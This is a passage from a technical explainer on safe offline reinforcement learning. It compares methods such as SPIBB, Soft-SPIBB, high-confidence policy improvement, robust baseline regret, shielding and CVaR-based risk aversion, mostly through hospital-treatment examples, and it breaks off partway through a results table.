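The extra steps enlarge the model to as many as S²A states, but the required count now grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than roughly in proportion to it. Because each step has just two outcomes, a second version of the bound replaces the general inequality with one based on the beta distribution, which makes the bound even tighter.

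A rough calculation based on this construction gives about half of the 33 million. The saving is much larger for a model with the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions. With the same values of γ, δ and ζ relative to Vmax, the older formula requires about 680 million observations of each action in each state, while the newer approach requires about 30 million. The sepsis training data that Sonabend-W and colleagues used held about 104,000 observations in total.

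### Results in a gridworld and in random models

The theorem guarantees nothing at the values of N∧ that people use, so the case for SPIBB rests on simulations. In the first, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the bottom left to the top right corner and earns a reward of 1 on arrival. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6.

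Laroche and colleagues used datasets of 10 to 10,000 episodes. They repeated the training 100,000 times and judged safety by CVaR at 1% over training runs.

Standard learning without a threshold beat the baseline on average, but its average did not rise steadily with more data and stayed well below that of the best policy. Its worst 1% of runs were poor even on some very large datasets. The baseline took some actions only once or twice in thousands of episodes, so a lucky result could make one of them look best.

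Both versions of SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, except that the stricter version fell slightly below it with a low N∧ and only ten episodes. A higher N∧ kept the policies closer to the baseline, but even at N∧ = 20 they came close to the best policy on large datasets. A high N∧ therefore limits improvement most when records are scarce, because in a large dataset most useful actions pass a threshold of this size.

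The main rival on average performance was RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward of an action seen N times. At κ = 0.003 its average was among the best, though some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. κ was much harder to set than N∧. At 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect, and at 0.004 the agent avoided the goal altogether because few records came from that part of the grid.

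High-confidence policy improvement, another rival method, accepts a policy if a lower confidence bound on its value is high enough. Laroche and colleagues searched over its failure probability δ and chose 0.9 as the best compromise, which means a nominal confidence of 10%. Both methods in the comparison therefore ran at settings where their guarantees meant little.

They also collected the data with a purely random policy while keeping the same baseline as the fallback. Both versions of SPIBB were then not fully safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 episodes or fewer. The variant also lost its advantage over the stricter version. When a competent baseline collects the data, a rare action is usually a poor one, so dropping it tends to help, but an action's rarity under a random policy doesn't indicate its quality.

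In the second set of simulations, the researchers varied the quality of the baseline in randomly generated environments with four actions and 50 states (25 according to the paper's appendix). With a baseline only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, standard learning and RaMDP had the best average performance and were also safer than SPIBB. A weak baseline is easy to beat, so protecting it mostly delays improvement. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones.

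When the baseline was nine tenths of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, the paper counts only the SPIBB methods as safe in the worst 1% of runs. Its standard for safety allows some loss. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the best policy 1, it treats a score of −0.5 as still good. For this baseline, that is a loss of 5% of the distance between random behaviour and the best policy. Laroche and colleagues say that their theorem predicts such a loss, but at N∧ = 10 the theorem allows a loss of any size, so only the experiments show that the loss is small.

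### A budget in place of a cut-off

With N∧ = 25, SPIBB gives an action seen 24 times no more freedom than one never seen, while one more observation could earn it most of the probability. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cut-off with a budget ε for each state:

Σ over actions of e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − baseline(a|s)| ≤ ε, where e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) ).

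Soft-SPIBB sets a budget, ε, for changing the baseline policy's action probabilities. Every change uses some of the budget, and a change to a rarely seen action uses more. At ε = 0 the method copies the baseline, and a larger ε allows larger departures from it.

In the four-action example, with the same S, A and δ as before, e is 2.26 for A, 1.13 for B, 1.31 for C and 1.60 for D. Moving A's probability of 0.1 to D uses 0.1 × (2.26 + 1.60), or 0.39, of ε. If ε is 1, the remaining 0.61 is enough to move another 0.22 from B to D. D's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.52, and the policy's estimated value is 3.35, more than either version of SPIBB reached at N∧ = 25. But over half the patients in this state would get a treatment that doctors had tried only 20 times.

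On the random environments with a strong baseline, Soft-SPIBB nevertheless beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of training runs. Values of ε between 0.5 and 2 worked best. Soft-SPIBB's performance also changed more smoothly with ε than RaMDP's did with κ.

Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed a safety proof, but it assumes that uncertainty grows, on average, by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption is false in general. Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment and then split evenly between two states. Each state has 50 records, so the uncertainty there is √2, or 1.41, times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. In random environments of the same kind, Scholl and colleagues never found the assumption to hold everywhere for any discount factor above 0.6.

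Adding a second condition repaired the proof. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline, judged by the total rewards recorded after each action. The loss is then at most εGmax/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where Gmax is the largest total reward possible in one episode. The proof also requires the recorded totals for each action to be independent, which repeated visits by the same patient would violate.

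Scholl and colleagues also proposed a version that, like the SPIBB variant, counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. It has no guarantee, but it did best of the SPIBB family on both of their benchmarks, the random environments and Wet Chicken. In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over.

Over 10,000 training runs per method, the methods that penalise uncertain actions had higher averages, but those that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with few records. The settings that performed best in a grid search again had no guarantee. They were N∧ = 10 for the random environments, N∧ = 7 for Wet Chicken, and δ = 1, a nominal confidence of zero, for every version of Soft-SPIBB.

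### When the baseline policy is itself an estimate

SPIBB needs the probability that the baseline policy takes each action in each state. A company that logs its own software's decisions has these probabilities, but nobody has them for a hospital's doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the records as the fraction of visits to a state in which each action was taken.

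Their theorem adds a second term to the tolerated loss:

[2 Rmax / (1 − γ)] × √( (3 · S · A + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ).

Rmax is the largest reward in one step, n is the number of recorded episodes, and the failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. No choice of N∧ reduces this term, because it comes from uncertainty about what the baseline policy was. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and δ′ = 0.025, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes. Collecting more observations from the same patients does not help, because each patient's later states depend on earlier ones.

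In the random environments, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did slightly better on average than SPIBB with the true one, but its worst runs on small datasets were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline itself. A harder test used a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously. Because no two states are identical, the researchers replaced the count with a sum of similarities, in which a recorded case with the same action adds less the further its state is from the current one. They trained on 1,000 datasets of each size. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average.

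| Recorded steps | Baseline probabilities | Policies that beat the baseline | Mean score | Score at the 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | known | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| 10,000 | estimated by a neural network | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| 3,000 | known | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| 3,000 | estimated by a neural network | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 |

Estimating the baseline did modest harm with 10,000 steps, but with 3,000 the policy beat the true baseline only slightly more than half the time. Soft-SPIBB beat it 76% of the time with the same estimated baseline. The threshold N∧ was lowered from 3 for the larger datasets to 1 for the smaller ones to leave the method room to improve, so it was less strict when there were fewer records. Clinical studies always have to estimate the baseline, and they often have few patients.

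### What a count leaves out

A minimum count does not depend on the size of the apparent gain. In the earlier hospital example, the new treatment that saved 8 of 10 patients passes at N∧ = 10, although its null probability is 0.31. Suppose instead that the usual treatment saves only 20% of patients, and that all nine patients given the new one survived. With a uniform prior, the null probability is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, yet N∧ = 10 blocks the change.

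A fixed N∧ also does not account for how noisy the outcome is. For a gain d to exceed 1.64 times its standard error (α = 0.05), the records must contain about (1.64 σ/d)² observations, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and the baseline's value is already known. A gain of 0.1 requires 43 observations if σ is 0.4, but only three if σ is 0.1. A gain of 0.02 with σ = 0.4 requires more than 1,000. No single N∧ suits all three cases, and a dataset with many states will contain cases of every kind.

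Scholl and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance by running their corrected version of Soft-SPIBB on Wet Chicken with two error functions, one using only the count and the other also using the variance of the recorded results. Both guaranteed a value of at least 21.5, compared with the baseline's value of 29.5. After a million recorded steps, the mean of the worst 1% of training runs was 32.1 with the count alone and 35.4 with the variance. Including the variance more than doubled the improvement over the baseline, from 2.6 to 5.9.

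A third method, DUIPI, reached 38.0 on the same data, with an estimated lower bound of 37.6. It computes the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value, so it weighs the size of a gain against its uncertainty, much as the null probability does. Its bound depends on approximations, including that values are normally distributed and errors are uncorrelated. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI only reproduced the baseline's most common actions.

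However, variance estimates are least reliable where records are few. The sepsis treatment with six survivors out of six has a sample variance of zero, so a method that relied on this figure would treat a 100% survival rate as certain. To prevent this, the variance-based bound that Scholl and colleagues used includes an extra term that shrinks as the count grows. This term makes the bound looser than the simple count-based one when observations are very few. DUIPI had a related fault and sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the records. Its results improved greatly once Scholl and colleagues barred such actions wherever they could.

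## Requiring the whole policy to beat current practice

Count thresholds and null probabilities apply to one decision at a time. A hospital mostly needs to know whether the new policy as a whole will do worse than its doctors. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual requirement as

P( V(new policy) ≥ V(baseline policy) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

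If the reward is survival, ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 mean there is at most a 5% chance that the survival rate under the new policy is more than one percentage point below that of current practice. SPIBB's theorem gives the same kind of guarantee, but it needs millions of observations to rule out any realistic loss. Other methods either test the finished policy on data from patients not used in training, or search for a policy that does well in every plausible model of the disease.

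### What the probability refers to

Most of these methods use δ in its frequentist sense, as a share of possible datasets. δ therefore describes the method, though it is easy to misread as describing a policy that has already passed.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each test a different candidate policy with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05. If 900 of the candidates are slightly worse than current practice, up to 45 of them are expected to pass by luck. If 45 do pass, along with half of the 100 better candidates, hospitals adopt 95 new policies, 45 of which (47%) do harm. The guarantee still holds, because no hospital had more than a 5% chance of adopting a harmful policy.

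In the Bayesian sense, δ is a probability given the available records. A hospital that knew how rarely candidate policies succeed could include that knowledge in the prior and would adopt fewer bad policies. As with ESRL, the reliability of the result then depends on the accuracy of the prior.

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor developed a Bayesian version for sequential decisions in 2010, the *percentile criterion*. It looks for the policy π and the highest number y that satisfy

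P( V(π) ≥ y | records ) ≥ 1 − δ.

At δ = 0.05, the new treatment in the earlier hospital example has y = 0.53 if it saved 8 of 10 patients and y = 0.73 if it saved 80 of 100. The usual treatment saves 70%, so only the larger record justifies a switch. When a single decision is compared with a baseline of known value, this is the null probability test with δ in place of α. Over a long treatment, the two tests differ because the percentile criterion lets gains at some decisions offset losses at others. Delage and Mannor found that some versions of the percentile problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

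### Testing a candidate on new patients

Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use the same scheme in this form:

1. Split the patients into a training set and a test set.
2. Learn a candidate policy from the training set.
3. On the test set, estimate the candidate's gain over the baseline and calculate a lower confidence bound for that gain.
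4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is above zero. Otherwise keep the baseline.

Unlike ESRL's two halves, the two sets contain different patients, so a lucky run of survivors in the training set doesn't reappear in the test. The split also leaves fewer records for training the candidate.

Suppose doctors have chosen between treatments A and B by coin toss, and the candidate policy always gives B. Of 1,000 test patients, 500 received A and 350 of them survived, while 500 received B and 390 of them survived. Importance sampling gives a weight of 2 to each patient who received B and 0 to the others, so the candidate's estimated value is 2 × 390/1,000 = 0.78. The baseline's is 0.74, so the gain is 0.04. The standard error of the gain is 0.027, and the lower bound is the gain minus z standard errors.

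| δ | z | Lower bound on the gain | Decision at ζ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | +0.005 | adopt |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | −0.005 | keep baseline |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | −0.023 | keep baseline |

The candidate passes at δ = 0.1 but fails at 0.01, where it would need about 2,500 test patients to pass with the same estimated gain. A hospital willing to accept a loss of 0.025 could adopt it at δ = 0.01 without more test data, so a stricter δ makes little difference if the hospital loosens ζ to match.

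The choice of estimator can matter as much as δ. A *doubly robust* estimator first predicts each patient's outcome, then applies the importance weights only to the prediction errors. With accurate predictions, it would halve the standard error here to 0.014, and the candidate would pass at δ = 0.01 with a lower bound of +0.008. The type of bound also matters. The table uses a normal approximation, which is accurate for large samples. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, the candidate would fail even at δ = 0.1 and would need about 2,900 test patients to pass.

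### Choosing among several candidates

A hospital could also train several candidates with different levels of risk aversion and adopt the one with the highest lower bound. But testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. With five independent candidates, each exactly as good as the baseline, the chance that at least one passes at δ = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of k candidates at δ/k.

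The table shows three invented candidates, with gains and bounds in survivors per hundred patients. The bounds include the correction.

| Candidate | Estimated gain | Standard error | Bound at δ = 0.3 | Bound at δ = 0.03 | Bound at δ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | **0.1** |
| Moderate | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | **0.7** | −0.3 |
| Bold | 7.0 | 3.5 | **2.5** | −1.1 | −3.8 |

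As δ falls, the choice moves from the bold candidate to the moderate one and then to the timid one. If δ falls slightly further, no candidate passes and the baseline stays in place. With only one candidate, changing δ could only affect whether that candidate is accepted or rejected.

Sawarni and colleagues generate such a range of candidates by letting a policy abstain. Their method takes a class of simple rules, such as small decision trees that choose between two treatments, and finds the rule with the highest estimated value. It then collects the other rules whose estimates are too close to the highest for the data to separate them. It turns each of these into a policy that abstains wherever the rule disagrees with the top one, and uses a second part of the training data to choose among these policies. Each abstention receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus p. If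 the true effects were known, abstaining would be the better choice wherever the treatments' outcomes differ by less than 2p on average, so a larger bonus makes the policy abstain more often.

The baseline policy then decides for every patient on whom the learned policy abstains, and the method tests the combined policy. It tries bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in that order and adopts the first policy that passes the test, using a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

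In simulations with δ = 0.05 and more than 2,000 repetitions, the rate of policies that passed but were worse than the baseline stayed at or below 0.05. With 1,000 or more records, the method improved on the baseline more often, and by more, than both versions of high-confidence policy improvement that Sawarni and colleagues tried. With 500 or fewer, testing only the best-looking rule worked better, plausibly because correcting for five tests raises z from 1.64 to 2.33, which is harder to pass with little data.

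The error rate is encouraging but imprecise, because each setting had only 100 repetitions. A method with a true error rate of 8% would make five or fewer errors in 100 repetitions nearly one time in five. The simulations also used known treatment probabilities, which clinical records don't include.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies lower-bound selection to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a separate scoring model picks one. The baseline is N = 1, and a larger N departs further from it. Because the scoring model is imperfect, it can pick answers that score well but are wrong when N is larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall.

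Their rule estimates the gain for each candidate N and picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. To set the bounds, it simulates how the errors of all the estimates move together, rather than dividing δ by the number of candidates as Bonferroni does. This makes the bounds less conservative, because the errors for neighbouring values of N are strongly correlated. The probability that the chosen N does harm is at most δ (α in the paper) plus an error that vanishes as the number of records grows, so the guarantee is approximate for any real dataset.

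They tested the rule with three language models and two scoring models. In one comparison, which paired a relatively strong language model with a scoring model prone to misleading scores, the rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated value. Fixing N at 256 often did harm.

Their simulations also show why bold candidates have wide bounds. With outcomes between 0 and 1, a 95% interval for the value was 0.052 wide at N = 8 and 0.455 wide at N = 256. At N = 256, only about the top 2% of recorded answers get an importance weight above 1, so a few records determine the estimate.

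### Training on the lower bound itself

A method can also train the policy to maximise the lower bound itself, which is the policy's estimated value minus a margin for error. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) does this for search engines, where the baseline is the ranking system in use and the records are clicks. The margin grows with the difference between how the new and old systems expose documents to users. The margin's weight is proportional to √((1 − δ)/(δN)), where N is the number of recorded interactions.

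Gupta simulated clicks on three public datasets, trained on between 100 and a billion interactions, and averaged ten runs. Gupta measured performance with NDCG@5, which scores the top five results from 0 to 1. On the Istella dataset, the system in use scored 0.635. With 400 interactions, the policy trained without the margin scored 0.576, and the policy trained with it scored 0.635. After a billion interactions, both reached 0.706.

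Gupta then varied δ from 0.1 to 0.00001. At 0.1 the results were very close to those without a margin, and as δ fell they moved towards those of the system in use. The results barely differed between 0.0001 and 0.00001. Gupta saw no drawback to the smallest value and concluded that δ needs no tuning if it is low enough.

That conclusion may not carry over to medicine. As δ falls from 0.1 to 0.00001, the weight on the margin rises from 3/√N to 316/√N, so it takes about 11,000 times as many records to bring the weight back down to its original level. An intensive-care unit can't collect that many, though a search engine can in time. Values of δ are also not comparable between methods, because over the same range the z of the normal approximation rises only from 1.28 to 4.26.

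By contrast, a smaller δ made a second version of the method considerably worse. This version's margin measured how far the new system departed from the exact rankings in the records, and the method had to estimate the old system's probabilities from how often each result appeared in each position. Those frequencies were very noisy, so the extra weight that a smaller δ put on the margin pushed the new system towards copying noise. A smaller δ helps only if the method can reliably measure the distance from the baseline. Even the successful version did worse than the old system until it had about 125 to 400 interactions. Gupta attributes this to the same need to estimate the old system's behaviour.

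### Why long treatments make the bound wide

The simulations by Sawarni and colleagues, Schweisthal and colleagues, and Gupta all involve one decision per case. When each case involves many decisions, the importance weights multiply together, and the bound soon becomes useless.

Suppose doctors take the most common action 80% of the time at every step, and the candidate policy always takes it. This is a mild change. The table assumes 1,000 test patients, of whom 74% survive regardless of treatment.

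| Steps | Patients whose whole history matches the candidate | Weight of each | Margin for error at δ = 0.1, survivors per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 328 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 107 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 87 | 32 |

At 20 steps, the test uses data from 12 patients. No policy could pass, because even saving every patient would add only 26 survivors per hundred. The normal approximation is also unreliable with so few patients.

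Using fewer decision steps, for example one per day, narrows the bound but gives the policy fewer chances to adjust treatment. Replacing the weights with a model of the disease avoids multiplying weights across steps, but the uncertainty then lies in the model.

### The worst case over plausible models

A *robust decision process* replaces each estimated probability in the model with a set of plausible ones and judges a policy by its value under the worst of them. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses all the distributions over next states within a distance e of the observed frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model lies inside all these sets at once. Soft-SPIBB uses the same error term, except for an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, to weight changes to the policy.

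The method easily finds the worst case in a single step by moving a probability of e/2 from the best next states to the worst ones. Suppose that, in a model with 25 states and 4 actions, a treatment led to recovery in 80 of 100 cases and death in the other 20. At δ = 0.05, e is 0.71 and the worst plausible recovery rate is 0.45. At δ = 0.001, e is 0.76 and the rate is 0.42. As in SPIBB's theorem, the term 2^S affects e more than δ does, so the worst case is already severe at δ = 0.05.

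It is also severe because, to keep the calculation manageable, the method picks the worst distribution for each state and action separately, as if every estimate could be wrong in the harmful direction at once. If ten independent errors each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, but ten errors of size 1 in the harmful direction add up to 10.

A common safety test accepts a new policy only if its value in its worst plausible model is higher than the baseline's value in its best one. Petrik and colleagues show with a small example how this test can keep an inferior baseline. Both policies pass through a state where the outcome is very uncertain and take the same action there. They differ only in an earlier state that the records cover well, where the new policy earns 1 more.

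| | If the uncertain state is good | If the uncertain state is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

The test compares −9 with +10 and keeps the baseline, even though the new policy is better by 1 in both models. The baseline would fail the same test against itself. Changing the size of the uncertain outcome can make the missed gain an arbitrarily small part of the apparent risk, and the test will still reject the new policy.

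Petrik and colleagues instead compare both policies in the same model, and look for the policy with the largest gain in the model where that gain is smallest:

maximise over π the minimum over plausible models M of [ V(π, M) − V(baseline, M) ].

This approach, called *robust baseline regret*, finds the gain of 1 in the example and adopts the new policy. The baseline always scores zero, so the chosen policy can never score below zero. The policy can also follow the baseline in states where the model is poor and depart from it where the model is good, whereas a test of a finished policy can only accept or reject the whole policy.

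The best policy under this rule may have to choose at random. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 in the first plausible model and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees a gain of zero, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees 1/2. In a hospital, this would mean randomising patients between two treatments. Most hospitals would need ethical approval to do that, but it would also produce the data to settle which treatment is better.

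Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Their practical version assumes that the model is exactly right about the baseline's actions, which leaves only the new policy's value uncertain. This is reasonable if the baseline produced the records, because the records then cover its actions best. But the assumption weakens the guarantee where even the usual treatment is rare in the records, as it is for unusual patients.

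The practical version clearly beat the ordinary robust test when data were scarce in a model of customers using a website, with results averaged over 40 runs. Trusting the estimated model outright could produce policies much worse than the baseline. Tests on buying and selling stored electricity gave similar results in most cases, but these were averaged over only five runs.

### Adding a limit on unsafe states

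A policy can match the baseline's value and still lead some patients into states that doctors want to avoid under all circumstances, if gains elsewhere offset the harm. A *shield* removes actions that carry too high a risk of reaching such states. Galesloot and colleagues introduced shields to offline learning in 2026 by building them from a robust model.

The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The method uses the records to calculate an interval for the probability of each transition. All the intervals contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then finds the worst-case probability that each action leads to an unsafe state before a target, assuming the safest possible decisions afterwards. The shield removes the action if this probability reaches a threshold θ. SPIBB then improves the policy using only the remaining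 actions.

They tested this on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 training runs per experiment, δ = 0.1 and mostly θ = 0.2. With small datasets, shielded SPIBB did better than ordinary SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and their results tended to converge as the data grew. The gain was largest in a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

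Some of this gain must come from information the user supplies rather than from the records. In the randomly generated task, which has 50 states, the interval around a transition probability is ±0.83 after seven observations and narrows to ±0.1 only after about 480. With little data, the shield mostly relies on the list of unsafe states and possible transitions, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't receive.

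The limit θ also applies to each action separately. Suppose an action has a 15% risk of leading to an unsafe state and otherwise leaves a completely safe route to the target. It passes at θ = 0.2. The shield permits a policy that takes such an action five times in a row, even though the policy has a 56% chance of ending in an unsafe state, because Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation feasible. In states where no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the actions that come closest.

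The method also changes the baseline before SPIBB starts, removing unsafe actions and spreading their probability evenly over the safe ones. Any guarantee of improvement is relative to this altered baseline, which nobody has used in practice and which may have a lower value than the original.

### Hidden differences between patients

δ limits only the errors that come from having a finite sample, so like the other thresholds it can't catch confounding. In the example with treatments A and B, doctors chose by the toss of a coin. Suppose instead that they tended to give B to patients who looked less ill, and that the records leave this out. If 90% of mildly ill patients and 58% of severely ill patients survive under either treatment, and 62.5% of those given B are mildly ill compared with 37.5% of those given A, then 78% survive with B and 70% with A. These are the figures in the example, yet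 B saves nobody.

A strict δ would at least reject the candidate with 1,000 test patients, but with 100,000 the candidate would pass even at δ = 0.000001. Sawarni and colleagues explicitly assume that there are no such hidden differences, and their test cannot check this assumption.

One partial remedy is to widen the set of plausible models. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou that allows the doctors' treatment probabilities to differ from the estimated ones because of unrecorded factors, and picks the policy with the best worst case. The user has to specify how strong those factors could be, which can't be estimated from the records.

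### Actions that nobody has tried

Importance sampling fails if the candidate uses an action that never appears in the records. No patient's history matches, so every weight is zero and so is the estimated value. An estimate of zero would imply that every patient dies under the candidate if survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, but that every patient survives if survival is scored as 0 and death as −1. Under the second scoring, the candidate would pass at a very small δ. Sawarni and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that every patient had some minimum chance of receiving either treatment.

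Many official rules leave no such chance, because they always give the same recommendation in the same circumstances. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system advises judges on whether to release arrested people before trial. One part of the system flags a raised risk of new violent crime. It gives two points for a current violent offence, or three if the person is 20 or younger, and adds points for a pending charge and for earlier convictions. It flags anyone with four or more points. It has never flagged anyone with three, so the records contain no direct evidence of what would happen if it did.

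Ben-Michael and colleagues fill the gap by assuming something about how outcomes vary, such as a limit on how much an action's expected outcome can change from one level of a score to the next. Suppose an existing rule uses an action only at level 10 and above, and 62% of people at level 10 do well with it. If the success rate changes by at most 1 percentage point per level, the action must succeed at least 59% of the time at level 7. If 57% of people at level 7 do well under the existing rule, switching them to the action is safe. If the rate could change by 2 points per level, the guaranteed minimum would be 56%, which is below 57%, so the existing rule would stay.

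The method is called *maximin* because it maximises the minimum value over all models that fit both the records and the assumption. In a simulated example with a score of this kind, the best rule would have used one action everywhere and raised the average outcome by 4.2%. The maximin rule extended the action from level 10 down to level 4 and gained 2.5%. Without any assumption, the method returns the existing rule. If the assumption holds and there are enough data to ignore sampling error, the new rule can't be worse than the old one. But a false assumption can't be detected from the records, because the disputed cases never occurred.

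The application used 1,891 first arrests from a field experiment. The experiment randomly determined whether the judge saw the scores, and judges saw them in 948 cases, but the scores themselves always followed the fixed rule. There were 109 new violent crimes. The result depended on how heavily the user weighed such a crime against the harm of flagging someone. If the weight was low enough, the method could safely classify people as lower risk. If it was high, the method kept the existing rule. The method also kept the system's existing overall recommendations between cash bail and release on a signed promise, because the data were too noisy to support any change with reasonable certainty.

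## Protecting the worst-off patients or episodes

The thresholds described so far guard against mistakes about how well a treatment works. They would still let a hospital adopt a treatment known to leave one patient in twenty badly off, as long as the average result was high enough. The tail level q, the worst fraction of results that CVaR averages, is used to limit that kind of harm.

### Where the preferred treatment changes

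Suppose 5% of patients given treatment A have a severe complication and spend none of the next 90 days at home. The other 95% spend 80 days at home. Under treatment B, every patient spends 70 days at home.

For any q of at least 0.05, the worst fraction q of A's patients is made up of the 5% with the complication and some of those who spend 80 days at home. Therefore

CVaR_q(A) = 80 × (q − 0.05) / q = 80 − 4/q.

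This equals B's 70 days when q = 0.4.

| Tail level q, over patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary mean) | 76 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 70 |

A user who prefers B doesn't have to justify an exact value of q, such as 0.1, because every q below 0.4 leads to the same choice.

CVaR is also the lowest possible mean if each outcome's probability can be up to 1/q times its estimate. At q = 0.1, this raises A's complication rate from 5% to 50% and lowers its mean to 40. At q = 0.4, the complication rate rises to 12.5%, the rate at which A and B have the same mean. A low q therefore also gives some protection if the complication is more common than the records suggest.

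Giving more weight to the worst outcomes does not protect against a complication that is missing from the records, because there are no cases to weight. If only 20 patients had received A, there would be a 36% chance that none of them had the complication. A would then look better than B at every tail level.

### A fairness argument for the worst-off

In every 100 patients, choosing B over A gives 95 of them 10 fewer days at home each and the other five 70 more days each. The total falls by 600 days. One reason to accept this is that a day at home may matter more to someone who would otherwise have none than to someone who already has 70.

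Economists call the average welfare of the worst-off fraction α of a population its *α-expected welfare*. This is CVaR over patients, with α in place of q (not the significance threshold). At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0, only the worst-off person counts, which is close to the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are justified only if they benefit the least advantaged. Values in between give priority to people who do badly without letting a single case determine the result.

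How well this argument applies to A and B depends on who has the complication. If it occurs at random, every patient faces the same risk and gains six days on average from A, so many might choose A. If it mostly affects frail patients, A leaves them worse off so that others can gain. The α-expected welfare is the same in both cases because it depends only on the distribution of results, not on who gets them. If doctors can recognise frail patients in advance, the better policy is to give those patients B and everyone else A.

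Outcomes above the tail also don't affect the measure. Suppose a tenth of patients are so ill that they never spend more than 30 days at home, while all the others spend at least 50. At α = 0.1, a policy that cuts the others from 80 days to 55 scores the same as one that leaves them at 80. Maximising a weighted sum of the mean and the tail average avoids this, but the user has to choose the weight.

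### Learning the distribution of results

When treatment involves a sequence of decisions, calculating the tail requires the distribution of total reward after each action. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented the Offline Risk-Averse Actor-Critic (O-RAAC), which they describe as the first fully offline method for this. O-RAAC consists of three neural networks.

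The *critic* estimates the distribution of total reward. Given a state, an action and a level τ between 0 and 1, it estimates the total reward that a fraction τ of episodes fall below. At τ = 0.1, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the estimate down until about a tenth of episodes fall below it.

The *actor* searches for the action with the highest CVaR. The method calculates CVaR by averaging the critic's estimates at random levels between 0 and q.

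The *imitation model* generates actions like those in the records, and the actor can only adjust them:

action = imitated action + λ × adjustment.

The user sets q to control aversion to bad luck and λ to control how far the policy can move from the recorded actions.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues first tested the method without the imitation model, on a simulated car that learned by driving rather than from fixed records. Above a speed limit, the car risked a penalty of 25 with probability 0.2 at every step. An algorithm that maximised the mean drove at full power and earned 79.8 on average, but 15.6 in the worst tenth of episodes. The risk-averse version stayed below the limit and scored 48.0 on both measures, which cut the mean by 40% but tripled the average in the worst tenth. Another risk-averse method also drove at full power, because it modelled total rewards as normally distributed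 and so underestimated their spread.

The offline tests used three simulated robots from D4RL, a standard set of benchmarks. Each robot had one dataset from a mediocre policy ("medium") and one from a skilled policy ("expert"). The researchers added random penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. The table gives CVaR at 0.1 over episodes, with the mean in brackets.

| Robot and records | Baseline policy | Same method, maximising the mean | O-RAAC, q = 0.25 | O-RAAC, q = 0.1 |
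|---|---|---|---|---|
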